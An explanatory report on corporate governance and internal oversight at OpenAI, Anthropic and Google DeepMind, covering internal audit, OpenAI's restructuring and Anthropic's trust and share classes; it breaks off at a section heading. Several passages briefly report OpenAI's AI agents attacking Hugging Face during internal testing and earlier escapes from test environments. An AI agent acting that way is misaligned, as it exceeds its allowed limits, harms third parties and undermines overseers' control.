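# How AGI missions and corporate structures shape internal oversight at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

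## Missions, company forms and what internal audit is

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train some of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world. Their best-known products are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, respectively, and policy writers call the companies frontier developers. All three say they build AI to benefit humanity, but each has a different legal structure. OpenAI is a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. Google DeepMind is a laboratory inside Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation.

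These arrangements affect internal oversight, which covers all the ways a company can find out whether its own safeguards work and report the results to someone with the power to stop a release. A company that trains a dangerous model needs such oversight. One form, long familiar in banking, is internal audit, in which a team inside the company, independent of its senior managers, checks the company's controls and reports to the board of directors.

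### The missions

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Its 2018 statement of principles, the Charter, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), the law professor Lévesque quotes Google DeepMind's mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document about its model Claude, gives the company's mission as "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI".

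OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use the term AGI, though Google DeepMind presents it as something distant, writing of "AI — and ultimately artificial general intelligence". Anthropic writes instead of "transformative" and "powerful" AI in its constitution, and of "advanced AI" when stating its legal purpose in *Making AI systems you can rely on*. OpenAI may be using the term AGI less. The Charter uses it twelve times, while *Our principles*, a longer text by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), uses it twice, alongside "superintelligence" and "truly general AI".

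The choice of word matters mainly because OpenAI has attached consequences to "AGI". In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. The definition has also had financial consequences. The Decoder, relaying a report by The Information, described an agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft under which a system would count as AGI only if it could also generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. Google DeepMind has taken a graded approach. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, cites a 2023 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers set out five levels of AGI, starting from "Emerging". A scale like that gives no single date for AGI's arrival, whereas OpenAI's definition could give one, and someone would have to declare it.

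OpenAI has also changed the mission statement in its tax filings. As a tax-exempt nonprofit, it must describe its mission every year to the US tax authority, which can use the description to judge whether it still deserves the exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Willison (2026) collected the filings from 2016 to 2024. Through 2023 they included the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and mentioned safety in some form. The 2024 filing has neither, only a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. A scholar writing in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* takes this as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from the missing safety wording, since the new sentence matches the mission in OpenAI's Charter, which keeps its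 commitments on safety research. The removal of the financial phrase is harder to explain as an edit for brevity.

### Legal forms and control of the board

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a particular beneficiary or purpose. Company forms differ mainly in whom or what directors owe this duty to. OpenAI's Charter contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but humanity cannot sue a board, so the sentence's legal force depends on the company's legal form.

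In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive and owe their duty to the corporation and its shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out its surplus to owners. Its directors must pursue its stated purpose, and public authorities can hold them to account if they do not.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) sits between the two. Its shareholders can profit, and its founding documents name a public benefit that it will promote. According to Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit itself. OpenAI's for-profit company is also a PBC. The public benefit can be very broad, and a company can reword it. Willison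 (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate named the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions name the "long term benefit" of humanity.

Suppose a finished model would earn a lot of money but its safeguards have gaps. Directors of an ordinary corporation may delay the release, but they would normally justify the delay by the harm an accident could do to the company and its shareholders. Directors of a nonprofit would ask whether the release serves the nonprofit's purpose. Directors of a PBC may delay the release even if shareholders lose by it, and Anthropic has warned investors of this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes its filing on decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". However, the balancing duty does not rank the three interests, so the same directors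 could release the model despite the gaps and maintain that they had weighed everything the law requires.

Much therefore depends on who picks the directors. Instead of giving every share one vote, a company can issue classes of shares with unequal votes, which lets one group put in most of the money while another keeps control. Anthropic's ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each and together hold 49.9% of the vote on general matters. A single Class F share, which the seven founders direct jointly, holds the other 50.1%. A trust, in which trustees look after property for a beneficiary or a purpose instead of for themselves, can also hold shares. Anthropic's trust holds one Class T share, which pays no dividends but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves.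 They would have to change the directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive.

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, small groups of directors that each handle one subject. An audit committee usually oversees the accounts, and a nominating committee proposes new directors. Some boards now have a committee for AI safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members when the company filed for its listing: the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

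### The three lines model

Directors with full legal power over a company can still know very little about it. Most work part-time, and they get most of their information from the executives they supervise. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, treats this as a principal-agent problem. The board (the principal) is responsible for overseeing risk, while the executives (its agents) hold the information and may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) presents internal audit as the standard remedy. It places internal audit within the three lines model, a way of dividing risk work published by the Institute of Internal Auditors.

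The first line consists of the people who make the product and manage its risks. The second line advises, monitors and challenges them. Internal audit is the third line, and gives the board an independent view of the other two. An invented example shows how the three lines fit together, using the roles that *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) assigns inside an AI company.

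Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. An engineering team builds a filter that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. This team is the first line. It tests the filter, fixes any gaps it finds and reports the results upward. Responsibility runs from the research lead to the executive in charge of research or products.

The second line is a risk team that had no part in building the filter. It writes the standard the filter must meet, tracks figures such as the number of incidents, and challenges the engineers' work, for instance by asking why they tested only in English. The risk team is still part of management, and its head, the chief risk officer, reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

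Internal audit then examines both teams. The auditors read the logs, repeat some of the tests and perhaps hire outsiders to attack the filter. They find that the filter met the standard in March, that the engineers loosened it in May after customers complained about blocked chemistry homework, and that the risk team's reports still show the March result. Nobody has lied, but the engineers thought the change too small to mention, and the risk team saw only what the engineers passed on. The head of internal audit can report this to the board's audit committee without the chief executive's permission, and does. The directors can then order a repair, hold back the next release or replace an executive.

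In this case, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust that assessment. Schuett's example of an audit message is "their method for evaluating risks is flawed". A second risk team, however good, would not provide this independent check if it also answered to the chief executive.

The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it to banks. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. There is much less evidence that it reduces risk. In his 2022 article, Schuett found no high-quality study of the whole model's effect on risk, only studies of internal audit alone. One of these studies surveyed heads of audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited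 units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. The sample was small, and the study measured only perceived changes in risk.

Critics of the model's record in finance, whose objections Schuett collects, point out that the first line is rewarded for profit, that the second line often sits too close to the first or lacks the skill to challenge it, and that internal audit is only as good as the individuals in it. Others complain that the model is costly and bureaucratic, or fear that each of the three groups will rely on the others. Schuett replies that results depend mostly on how a company implements the model. That is plausible, but it also means that an organisation chart showing all three lines is weak evidence of working oversight.

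### Evaluations and audits

People use the word "audit" for several different checks, and AI companies also publish many test results that resemble audits without being any. In the case of the filter, the differences look like this:

| Check | Who carries it out | What it covers | Question in the case of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | The developer's own staff or outside testers | What a model can do or tends to do | Can a user still get help with a weapon? |
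| Internal audit of controls | A team inside the company that reports to the board | Whether the company's risk controls work | Do the engineers and the risk team run the filter as the board believes they do? |
| External audit | A body outside the company | A model, or the company's controls, against criteria fixed beforehand | Does an outsider agree that the filter and its upkeep meet the standard? |
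| Financial audit | An accounting firm, under the eye of the audit committee | The company's accounts | None; the auditors want to know whether the revenue figures are right |

An evaluation can be accurate while the control around it fails, as with the filter that passed in March. This is also true when outsiders do the testing. METR has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Schuett counts it as an auditor for his argument, though he notes that METR does not see itself as one. A test of how well a model performs autonomous tasks does not establish whether the developer's risk team is doing its job.

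Writers outside corporate governance often use "internal audit" more loosely, to mean any audit by a company's own staff, including a check of one model by colleagues of the people who built it. The strict sense requires a standing function that examines how the company manages risk and reports to the board without going through senior management. A safety team that reviews models and reports to the head of research does not meet this definition, even if its work is excellent.

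The audit committee typically oversees the financial audit and also receives internal audit's reports. A company can therefore have a busy audit committee, and even a large internal audit department, without anyone in either having examined an AI safeguard. Schuett observed in 2022 that most big technology companies had internal audit teams, but that these often neglected the risks AI poses to society.

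### From mission to oversight

The argument that connects missions to audit teams has two steps. A mission and a legal structure shape incentives by affecting who gains from a fast release, who can dismiss the chief executive, and what directors may put ahead of profit. Those incentives then shape the company's willingness to let someone independent look for faults and report them to people who can act. Either step can fail. Investors may press so hard that the structure changes nothing, or the structure may shield the leadership from investors without creating any other check on it, such as an independent auditor. It is also hard to separate the effect of a structure from that of the people who designed it, because there are only three companies to compare, each with its own founders and history.

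The aim of building AGI complicates the first step because it can make people more or less willing to have their work checked. People who believe they are building something very dangerous have every reason to want checks, but they may also come to see delay as the danger, because a less careful rival might get there first. Anthropic's account is compatible with both views. In *Claude's Constitution Overview*, the opening chapter of its constitution, Anthropic describes developing a potentially very dangerous technology as a "calculated bet" that safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming anyway.

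There are four broad views on how far these structures can protect safety. Those who designed the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic hold that a board with a duty to the mission, and some protection from investors, can put safety first when it costs money. Lévesque holds that the companies end up favouring their financial interests in such conflicts, whatever their form. Schuett argues that every frontier developer needs an internal audit function, because a board cannot oversee risks that it hears about only from management. Advocates of regulation answer that a company can weaken or abolish any check it adopts voluntarily, so the requirement must come from outside the company.

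## OpenAI: a company controlled by a nonprofit

OpenAI argues that it needs investors to pay for its research, but that if investors also chose its directors, little would hold those directors to the mission when it conflicted with profit. Investors therefore own most of the company, while a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the whole board. The Foundation also owns shares, so the company's growth pays for charitable work. OpenAI writes in *Our structure* that this makes its mission and its commercial success "advance together".

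The case for OpenAI's structure is strongest on safety. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and a committee of the Foundation can stop a release. Directors of an ordinary corporation have no such duty, and those of most PBCs need only balance the mission against other interests. OpenAI called the structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" when announcing it in October 2025. That claim is defensible on paper, but it is less certain that the Foundation's directors are independent enough of the company, and know enough about it, to use their powers.

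### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015 and applied for tax exemption the following year. TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*, an Associated Press report on that application, quotes OpenAI as saying it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". OpenAI also promised to make its research freely available. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the mission had stayed constant while the means had evolved, and that OpenAI now saw useful products as the best way to pursue it.

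In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft put in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. In return, Microsoft was to receive a portion of future profits, up to 100 times its initial investment, but no seat on the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit shrank but kept legal control of the company. Its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and it received $4,433 in contributions in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

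Investors then pushed OpenAI to change its structure. The $6.6 billion they invested in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in 2025 and attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, exchanging the old profit rights for ordinary shares. The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of it, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, which OpenAI valued at about $135 billion, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had claimed about 49% of profits before the deal.

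Later funding has probably diluted these stakes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, put the Foundation's holding at close to $200 billion in September 2026. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion. These figures imply a stake of about 23%, though both are rounded and may not refer to the same date.

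The Foundation elects the directors through a separate class of shares that only it holds, so these percentages don't measure control. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Foundation "ceded 74% control" in the restructuring, but 74% is the share of ordinary equity that others hold.

### What the profit cap did

Removing the cap changed who gains if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable. As a simplified example, suppose a single investor put $1 billion into the old company under a cap of 100 times, and the company paid the investor before the nonprofit. The investor would receive at most $100 billion, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. If the company paid out X billion dollars in total, the nonprofit would receive X − 100, or nothing if X was below 100. Under the 2025 rule, it receives 26% of every dollar, or 0.26X. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

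| Total paid out | Old rule: investor | Old rule: nonprofit | New rule: other shareholders | New rule: Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 37 | 13 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 74 | 26 |
| 135 | 100 | 35 | 100 | 35 |
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 370 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 740 | 260 |

The example leaves out dilution, employees' claims and differences between investors' terms. It still shows that the nonprofit does better under the new rule if OpenAI is merely successful, and far worse if OpenAI becomes the most profitable company in history. The nonprofit gets the same amount under both rules at about $135 billion.

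The cap did little to restrain investors in an ordinary year. The investor in the example kept every dollar below $100 billion, and so had good reason to want the next product out quickly. The investor stopped gaining from further profit only above the cap, and people expect profits on that scale if someone builds AGI. Other shareholders now gain 74 cents from each extra dollar at any level of profit, so they always have a financial interest in more growth.

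The Foundation's incentives also changed. Under the old rule, it gained nothing from moderate profits. Today, if delaying a release reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the Foundation would lose about $2.6 billion that it could have spent on medical research. OpenAI presents this link as a strength because the nonprofit's resources grow with the company. But the link also gives the people who must decide whether to delay a release a charitable reason not to do so.

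Some critics thought the Foundation had accepted too little. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price for the nonprofit's old rights would have left it with more than half of the shares. OpenAI points to the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at closing, so, ignoring any new shares, the condition implies a value above $5 trillion. The warrant would return some of the very large gains that the cap once reserved for the nonprofit, with the amount depending on how far the price exceeds the target.

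### The agreement with California's attorney general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state, so OpenAI needed him not to object to its recapitalization. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in exchange. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025), Bonta wrote that the concessions he secured would protect the charity's assets and ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, secured similar terms.

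**Appointing and removing directors (clauses 2 and 7).** The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, through its Class N shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create any other shares that vote on directors. A stock market listing would therefore not end the Foundation's control by itself. According to Sacra, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, though Altman later ruled one out for that year. The Foundation has these powers only while it keeps its Class N shares, and under clause 2 its own board decides whether to give them up.

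**The priority of the mission (clause 8).** On "safety and security issues", the company's directors must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Foundation is a stockholder, so the directors also may not consider the $2.6 billion in the example above. On everything else, such as prices or a takeover, the ordinary balancing duty of a PBC applies. The rule's reach depends heavily on what counts as a safety issue, which the memorandum does not define. Shortening testing by two weeks plainly counts, but promising a customer a launch date that leaves no time for those two weeks might be treated as a commercial decision.

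The **Safety and Security Committee** (clauses 9 to 11) is part of the Foundation's board. It oversees safety in the development and release of models, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that field. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

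**Directors on the nonprofit board only (clauses 10 and 14).** The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and he receives the same information as their members. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to serve only on the nonprofit board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same requirement.

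**Resources, audit and reporting (clauses 13, 16 and 17).** The company must give the Foundation the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The company must also have an Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors and report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The memorandum does not require an internal audit team. It places the Audit & Risk Committee in the company, while the safety committee, which can halt a release, belongs to the Foundation. If auditors found a fault in a safeguard and reported it to the Audit & Risk Committee, the finding would have to pass from the company to the Foundation, most likely through the safety committee's chair in his role as an observer.

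**Notice to the attorney general (clauses 18 to 20).** The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in the rights of its Class N shares. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. The notice period gives him time to investigate and, if necessary, go to court, but it does not give him a veto.

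Not For Private Gain had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judged the outcome "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the first plan, mainly because of the clauses on safety. A year later, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

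### The missing word "safely"

The best-known complaint about OpenAI's mission is that the company's 2024 tax filing, which is separate from the memorandum, no longer mentions safety. Fortune counted six changes to the mission statement in nine filings. Ebrahim, who noticed the latest change, argues that the lack of explicit safety language makes it harder to hold OpenAI's leaders accountable for safety. According to Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring*, OpenAI replied that its goal had stayed the same as the phrasing evolved.

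The governing text for OpenAI's mission is the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, not the tax filing, which only describes the mission. Clause 3 of the memorandum left that text unchanged and extended it to the company, and clause 8 added an explicit rule about safety decisions. OpenAI's directors probably have a firmer legal duty on safety now than the deleted word gave them. Ebrahim's worry is more justified for the public, who can read a one-line mission statement much more easily than a corporate charter. The tax filing also dropped the phrase about financial return just as OpenAI was lifting the limit on what investors could earn.

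### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. First, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the company's decision. The Safety and Security Committee is the last body in the process.

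Accounts differ on who has the final say on new models. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says it is the committee. A reader of the Preparedness Framework could easily conclude that it is the chief executive. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, and that the framework does not reflect the committee's power under the memorandum.

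The memorandum is the later document and a signed agreement with a state. Clause 11 lets the committee stop a release that the chief executive has approved, which gives it the final say on whether to stop one. No clause lets it order a release that he has refused, so his refusal can stand unless the company's board overrules him. This is the right arrangement for safety because two separate parties must be satisfied before a model is released.

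It is less clear whether each release needs the committee's approval in advance or goes ahead unless the committee objects. The contract that clause 9 requires should settle this, but OpenAI has not published it. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that there had been other delays when it wanted more data "prior to final review". His testimony suggests that the committee routinely reviews each major release beforehand.

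The Foundation's full board gave the committee its powers in a written consent of September 2024, and could presumably narrow them after notifying the attorney general. Ultimate authority therefore lies with the Foundation's directors as a group, most of whom also sit on the company's board.

A release decision comes too late to prevent harm during internal testing, which is when agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Clause 9 covers "model development" as well as deployment, so the committee has grounds to intervene before release. But it can only do so if someone tells it what is happening, and Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier escapes from its test environments.

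The first step in the chain also has a weak legal basis. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. California can penalize OpenAI under that law for breaching this framework. According to a comparison by Not For Private Gain, the new framework omits the duties that the Preparedness Framework assigns to the Safety Advisory Group. If so, OpenAI could bypass the group without breaching the framework that the state can enforce.

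### Two boards with nearly the same members

As of October 2026, the Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. They were chair Bret Taylor, Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. The other two, Carnegie Mellon professor Kolter and AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, served only on the Foundation's board.

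This overlap weakens the Foundation's most important power. If its board considered dismissing the company's directors for neglecting safety, nine of the eleven people present would be judging themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. That claim is too sweeping, given Kolter's later testimony and the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023. But both examples are poor evidence about the present boards, because the dismissal came before the current structure and the delay Kolter described was requested by a committee, which is a much smaller step than removing a director.

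OpenAI defends the overlap as a deliberate way "to avoid fragmented governance". This makes some sense, because a wholly separate Foundation board would depend on the company's directors for information, and they might not share bad news. Directors who sit on both boards already know whatever the company's board knows. But the overlap also leaves almost nobody on the Foundation's board to look at the company from outside. The memorandum's remedy for divided loyalty is an annual training course on directors' duties.

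Directors' outside interests add to the concern. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment published a year after the deal, lists several:

- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares in Cerebras.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, with which OpenAI has been negotiating to buy power.
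- Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI.

Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Vince, who runs BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Not For Private Gain notes that both banks are significant OpenAI customers.

Because of these ties, several directors gain in some way when OpenAI grows, and a long pause for safety would slow that growth. But the ties don't give anyone a direct reason to release an unsafe model. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so a majority is independent in the narrow sense of not being employees. Independence in the wider sense depends on whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgment, and clause 15 lets the company's own board decide that. The memorandum also requires a conflict-of-interest policy, but OpenAI has not disclosed its details.

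Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the two July appointments to a possible listing in 2027. The OpenAI Foundation stressed the bankers' experience of "disciplined governance" when it announced them. Vince, one of the two, was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, so at least one director has run a second-line risk function, which is standard at banks.

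Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met the requirement for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement states that he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing frontier models. He kept his government post but will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI.

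The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses Christiano's appointment to the board as the bare minimum, made amid an uproar over safety. The timing does look convenient, but a company interested only in appearances could have found a less critical candidate. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 15% over three years but stressed that the number was subjective. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

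The committee needs people to gather evidence for it, however expert its members are. They are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired staff to give away money. Taylor testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". The committee therefore depends on reports from the people it is supposed to check. The Foundation could address this under Clause 13, which lets it ask the company for staff at no cost and lets its board settle any disagreement about what it needs.

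## Anthropic: a company controlled by a trust and its founders

A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and the company's seven co-founders control most of the other votes that shareholders normally cast. Anthropic has no nonprofit above it. The trust dates from 2023, and Anthropic created the founders' special voting power for its stock market listing on 19 November 2026.

### The case for the trust

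When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, it justified the trust by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people outside it. A customer can negotiate a company's terms or leave, but someone injured by a weapon that a stranger built with the company's model had no contract with the company and so no chance to demand better safeguards. Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities on an unprecedented scale and thought laws and social norms had not caught up.

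Shareholders in an ordinary company can remove or sue its directors, and often pay them in shares. Becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) lets directors consider more than shareholders' interests, but still only shareholders can replace them. So Anthropic created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which votes on directors but gains nothing when the share price rises. The people who decide whether a director keeps her seat will therefore not lose money if she delays a profitable model.

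Anthropic wanted the trustees to intervene in extreme cases, such as a choice between testing a model for catastrophic risks and being first to market. It didn't expect them to intervene in everyday business, where it thought profit and public benefit mostly went together. It called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

Anthropic's trustees have better incentives than the OpenAI Foundation because, unlike the Foundation, they lose nothing if a delay lowers the company's value. But Anthropic's directors may still weigh shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions, so their duty on those questions is weaker than that of OpenAI's directors.

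### The trust and its members

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. Two years later it gave the trust a special class of shares, Class T. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), these shares would let the trust elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money.

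The trust is a purpose trust, so the trustees must serve a stated purpose instead of a named beneficiary. Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's. The trustees receive advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company. They can use that time to object or replace directors, but they cannot veto the actions.

The first five trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. By October 2026 only Shah, the chair, remained from the original group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the other three trustees at that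 time:

- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Anthropic stressed his experience in government when it appointed him.
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October.

The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic had welcomed to the trust for his background in law and international affairs, was no longer listed.

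### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes five classes of common stock, three of which carry voting rights but no claim on the company's profits or value.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
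| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

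General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg reports that a Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic set up holds 846.8 million of the Class N shares, or roughly 5% of the company. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so a partner can transfer votes that it could not cast itself.

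The board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, sets out who held them in early October, before the listing. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of the four seats elected by the trust, and the fourth was vacant. Holders of common shares elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. After the listing, the founders, with their 50.1%, decide who fills any seat that the trust does not.

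The founders have more than 50.1% of the vote because they also own Class A shares. Financial Express reports that those shares give each founder a further 1.6% of the total vote after the listing. This adds 11.2% across the seven founders, bringing them to about 61.3% if they all vote the same way.

Their financial stake is much smaller. Each founder kept about 240 million shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) put Anthropic's value at about $1.02 trillion if shares sold at $78, the top of the offered range, which implies roughly 13 billion shares. The seven founders would then own about 13% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and giving away 80% of their current holdings would leave them with less than 3%. Class F would still give them 50.1% of the vote, because neither their gifts nor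 issuing new shares can dilute it.

Founder control through special shares is no longer unusual. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. But most such companies do not let an outside trust choose most of their directors.

### When the founders' control ends

Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*, which relayed a report by The Information in September, added that three founders must each keep a minimum number of shares. That minimum seems low, since Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say.

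The founders' control can become more concentrated before it ends, because each remaining founder has one vote inside Founder LLC and a majority decides. With all seven remaining, four can direct 50.1% of the general vote. If four left, the other three would still hold Class F, and two of them could direct that share.

After Class F ends, Class A shareholders alone decide general matters. KSL reports that the board then splits into three groups of similar size, each serving a staggered three-year term. Shareholders who wanted to replace the directors they elect would have to wait for each group's term to end. Most large US companies now elect all directors every year, partly because staggered terms make boards less responsive. Staggered terms would also make it harder for a hostile buyer to take over Anthropic's board.

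Because Class T has no expiry date, the trust keeps it and becomes the strongest single influence on the board. Anthropic has also planned for what happens if Class T ceases to exist or passes to someone who does not share the company's mission. Provisions on its public benefit purpose would still bind the directors, but it is not obvious who would then have both the power and the wish to enforce them.

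### Public shareholders against the founders

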